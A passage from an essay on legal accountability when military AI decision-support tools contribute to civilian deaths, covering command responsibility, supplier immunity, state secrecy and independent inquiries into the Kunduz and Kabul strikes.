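Commanders already answer for the equipment they choose to use, and many people think this is enough. It is fair if the commander knew about a tool's weaknesses or ignored an obvious way to find out. But if a headquarters imposed the tool, the supplier recently changed it and the test report is secret, it is unfair to hold the commander responsible for risks nobody told them about.

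The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that human soldiers leave the same responsibility gap as autonomous weapons, because nobody is criminally responsible when a soldier kills civilians by accident. In his view, autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen that gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, disputes this way of comparing humans with machines.

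Heller's test is sensible, but the result depends on whether one counts the rate of blameless mistakes or their number. Suppose planners working by hand attack 100 targets and 2% of the attacks are blameless mistakes, while planners with a tool attack 1,000 targets and 1% of the attacks are. The tool halves the rate, but the number of blameless mistakes rises from two to ten. Whether the responsibility gap grew depends on how many attacks there would have been without the tool, and there are no public figures for that.

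Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, use the war in Gaza as a case study and conclude that decision-support systems are opening a dangerous gap in criminal accountability. They reject strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and want courts to adapt command responsibility and the rules on helping others to commit a crime. Strict liability would close the gap by convicting officers who did nothing wrong. Adapting the existing rules is fairer, but courts would need years of cases to do it, and few such cases reach a court.

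In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) points out that autonomous weapons could sink a cruise ship or shoot down an airliner without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody would be criminally liable. She argues that states should be liable for such harm, as companies are for accidents under civil law. This approach suits decision support well, because victims' families would not have to find one guilty person among the many people who contributed to a decision. But a government can rarely be sued without its consent, and states that lead in military AI have little reason to give it.

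### Blame falling on the nearest operator

The opposite danger is that one person takes the blame for everybody. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed it.

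One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the dark light to mean that it had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

The battle manager is in a similar position. The launch is recorded under her name with a reason she typed, but her screen showed one aircraft because of a rule she had never seen. The phrase "human in the loop" can make this worse because, as DiNapoli points out, it reassures people that somebody is accountable.

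*Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma in which blocking unsafe actions can prevent harm but may undermine the genuine moral responsibility that was the reason for having a human overseer. In its experiment, either some or all but one of six possible actions were greyed out. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiment does not cover cases where the operator's only remaining option is a bad one. If the battle manager's tool greyed out "wait for air traffic control" because of an incorrect deadline, it would be unfair to blame her for not waiting.

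Elish's point does not excuse every operator. If the screen had displayed a warning that the two signals might come from different aircraft, and the battle manager had dismissed it without reading it, she would share the fault. An inquiry should ask what a competent colleague with the same screen, training and time would have done.

### What the records prove about each person

Record number 37 is mostly about the battle manager. An investigator needs other documents to show what everybody else knew.

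| Actor | What record 37 shows | What else an investigator needs | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst at the neighbouring centre | Sent "probable military aircraft" without a source or time | That centre's log, showing whether the analyst knew it repeated the coastal receiver | Discipline for breaking a reporting rule |
| Regional air commander, who declared the aircraft hostile | Nothing; it ends before the declaration | A record of his screen, the time left and any answer from air traffic control | A criminal charge or discipline, if he ignored a known doubt |
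| Testing authority | The version and settings in use | Test reports on wrong merges, and who received them | Discipline for approving a known fault or hiding it |
| Procurement office | The merging rule was a default with no approval on file | The contract, acceptance papers and warnings from the supplier | Discipline; a claim against the state |
| Developer | The rule was the supplier's default | Fault reports, other customers' complaints, internal messages | A civil claim, if the developer has no immunity |

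A single dated message can change who is responsible. Suppose testers found that the tool wrongly merged two aircraft into one 12 times in 1,000 cases, and told the procurement office in March. If the office passed this on and the regional commander opened the file, he knew the tool could make this error. If the office did nothing, most of the fault lies with the office. If the testers had instead never tried reports without a distance, nobody would have known, and the question would be whether their test plan was negligent.

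A log may record that a warning reached a regional commander's inbox with 60 others that morning, but that doesn't prove he read it. To show that he knew its contents, an investigator would want a reply, a note or a decision that makes sense only if he had read it. An unread warning is still evidence in cases of command responsibility or negligence, because both can also apply to people who should have known.

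### Developers, contracts and secrecy

The developer's knowledge is usually the hardest to prove because the evidence is in the company's systems. This knowledge may also matter less than it should, since US law protects military suppliers from many claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter sued its manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

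The developer might fail the first condition on the facts of record 37, because the merging rule was its own default and nobody in the air force had approved it. At least one US appeals court has held that rubber-stamping a supplier's design is not enough. The third condition gives suppliers good reason to disclose faults, since they can lose the defence by hiding them.

Suppliers have had broader legal protection when their equipment is used in combat. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US and companies that had helped to build the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law bars claims against the government arising from combat activities in time of war, and the court extended that protection to the companies. One reason for the protection is that a company that feared lawsuits over every wartime death might refuse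 to supply defensive equipment or charge far more for it. However, the protection may leave the families of people killed by a design fault with no claim against the designer.

A contract can settle some questions of responsibility between the government and its supplier. It can require the supplier to report known faults within days, keep development records for as long as the air force keeps its logs, and give investigators access to both. It can also make the supplier pay for some failures, but suppliers will charge for accepting that risk, and a small company may not be able to insure against it. None of these terms helps an injured civilian directly, but the records they preserve could support a later claim.

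Secrecy can block that claim even if the records exist. Ashley Deeks, a law professor whom DiNapoli cites, calls the combination of government secrecy and opaque AI a "double black box". In the best-known US precedent, the widows of three civilian engineers sued after an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed in 1948, and they asked for the accident report. The government said the report contained military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold it without showing it to a judge. The families obtained the declassified report decades later. It described maintenance failures, and the families said it held no secrets worth protecting, but courts refused to reopen the case.

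### Independent review and its costs

The two Afghan inquiries were more independent in finding facts than in deciding on punishment. For Kunduz, Gen. John Campbell chose outside generals to investigate, then decided himself what to do about 12 of the 16 people. After Kabul, the inspector general reconstructed events without relying on earlier reviews. But Gen. Kenneth McKenzie, whose command had carried out the strike, was one of the two commanders who then advised on the consequences. Neither commander recommended discipline, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. The families had no way to tell whether McKenzie had judged the case fairly.

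Publication also depended on outside pressure. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) reports that the newspaper obtained the 66 pages on Kabul through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The pages showed that the military knew of civilian casualties within hours, though it did not officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September.

A stronger arrangement would give a civilian body with security clearances the power to investigate, much as the National Transportation Safety Board can for civil accidents. It would need the right to seize logs, because an independent reviewer who has to ask a command for evidence can examine only what the command hands over. When the Pentagon's inspector general's office investigated a 2019 US strike at Baghuz in Syria, an evaluator obtained video from several drones but could not find the footage from the one that had called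 in the strike, according to Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike Annotated*.

An international inquiry would be further from the chain of command, but harder to obtain. After Kunduz, MSF asked for an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under the First Additional Protocol. The commission needed the consent of the US and Afghanistan to investigate and did not receive that consent.

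The staff time needed for a review is manageable. If two reviewers had repeated the Kunduz interviews, spending half a day on each, and both had read all 3,000 pages at 20 pages an hour, the work would have taken about 100 person-days, or a month for a team of five. Reviewing a decision support tool would also require software engineers with security clearances, who are scarce and often work for the companies under review.

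Other drawbacks are more serious. Each new reader increases the risk of a leak, and an ally may stop sharing intelligence if outsiders can see it. Officers who are still fighting have to spend time with investigators, and they may speak less freely to a body that could refer them for prosecution. These drawbacks would be too great to accept for every near miss, but they are easier to justify when civilians have died and the command that would otherwise investigate chose the tool, set its rules or approved the attack.
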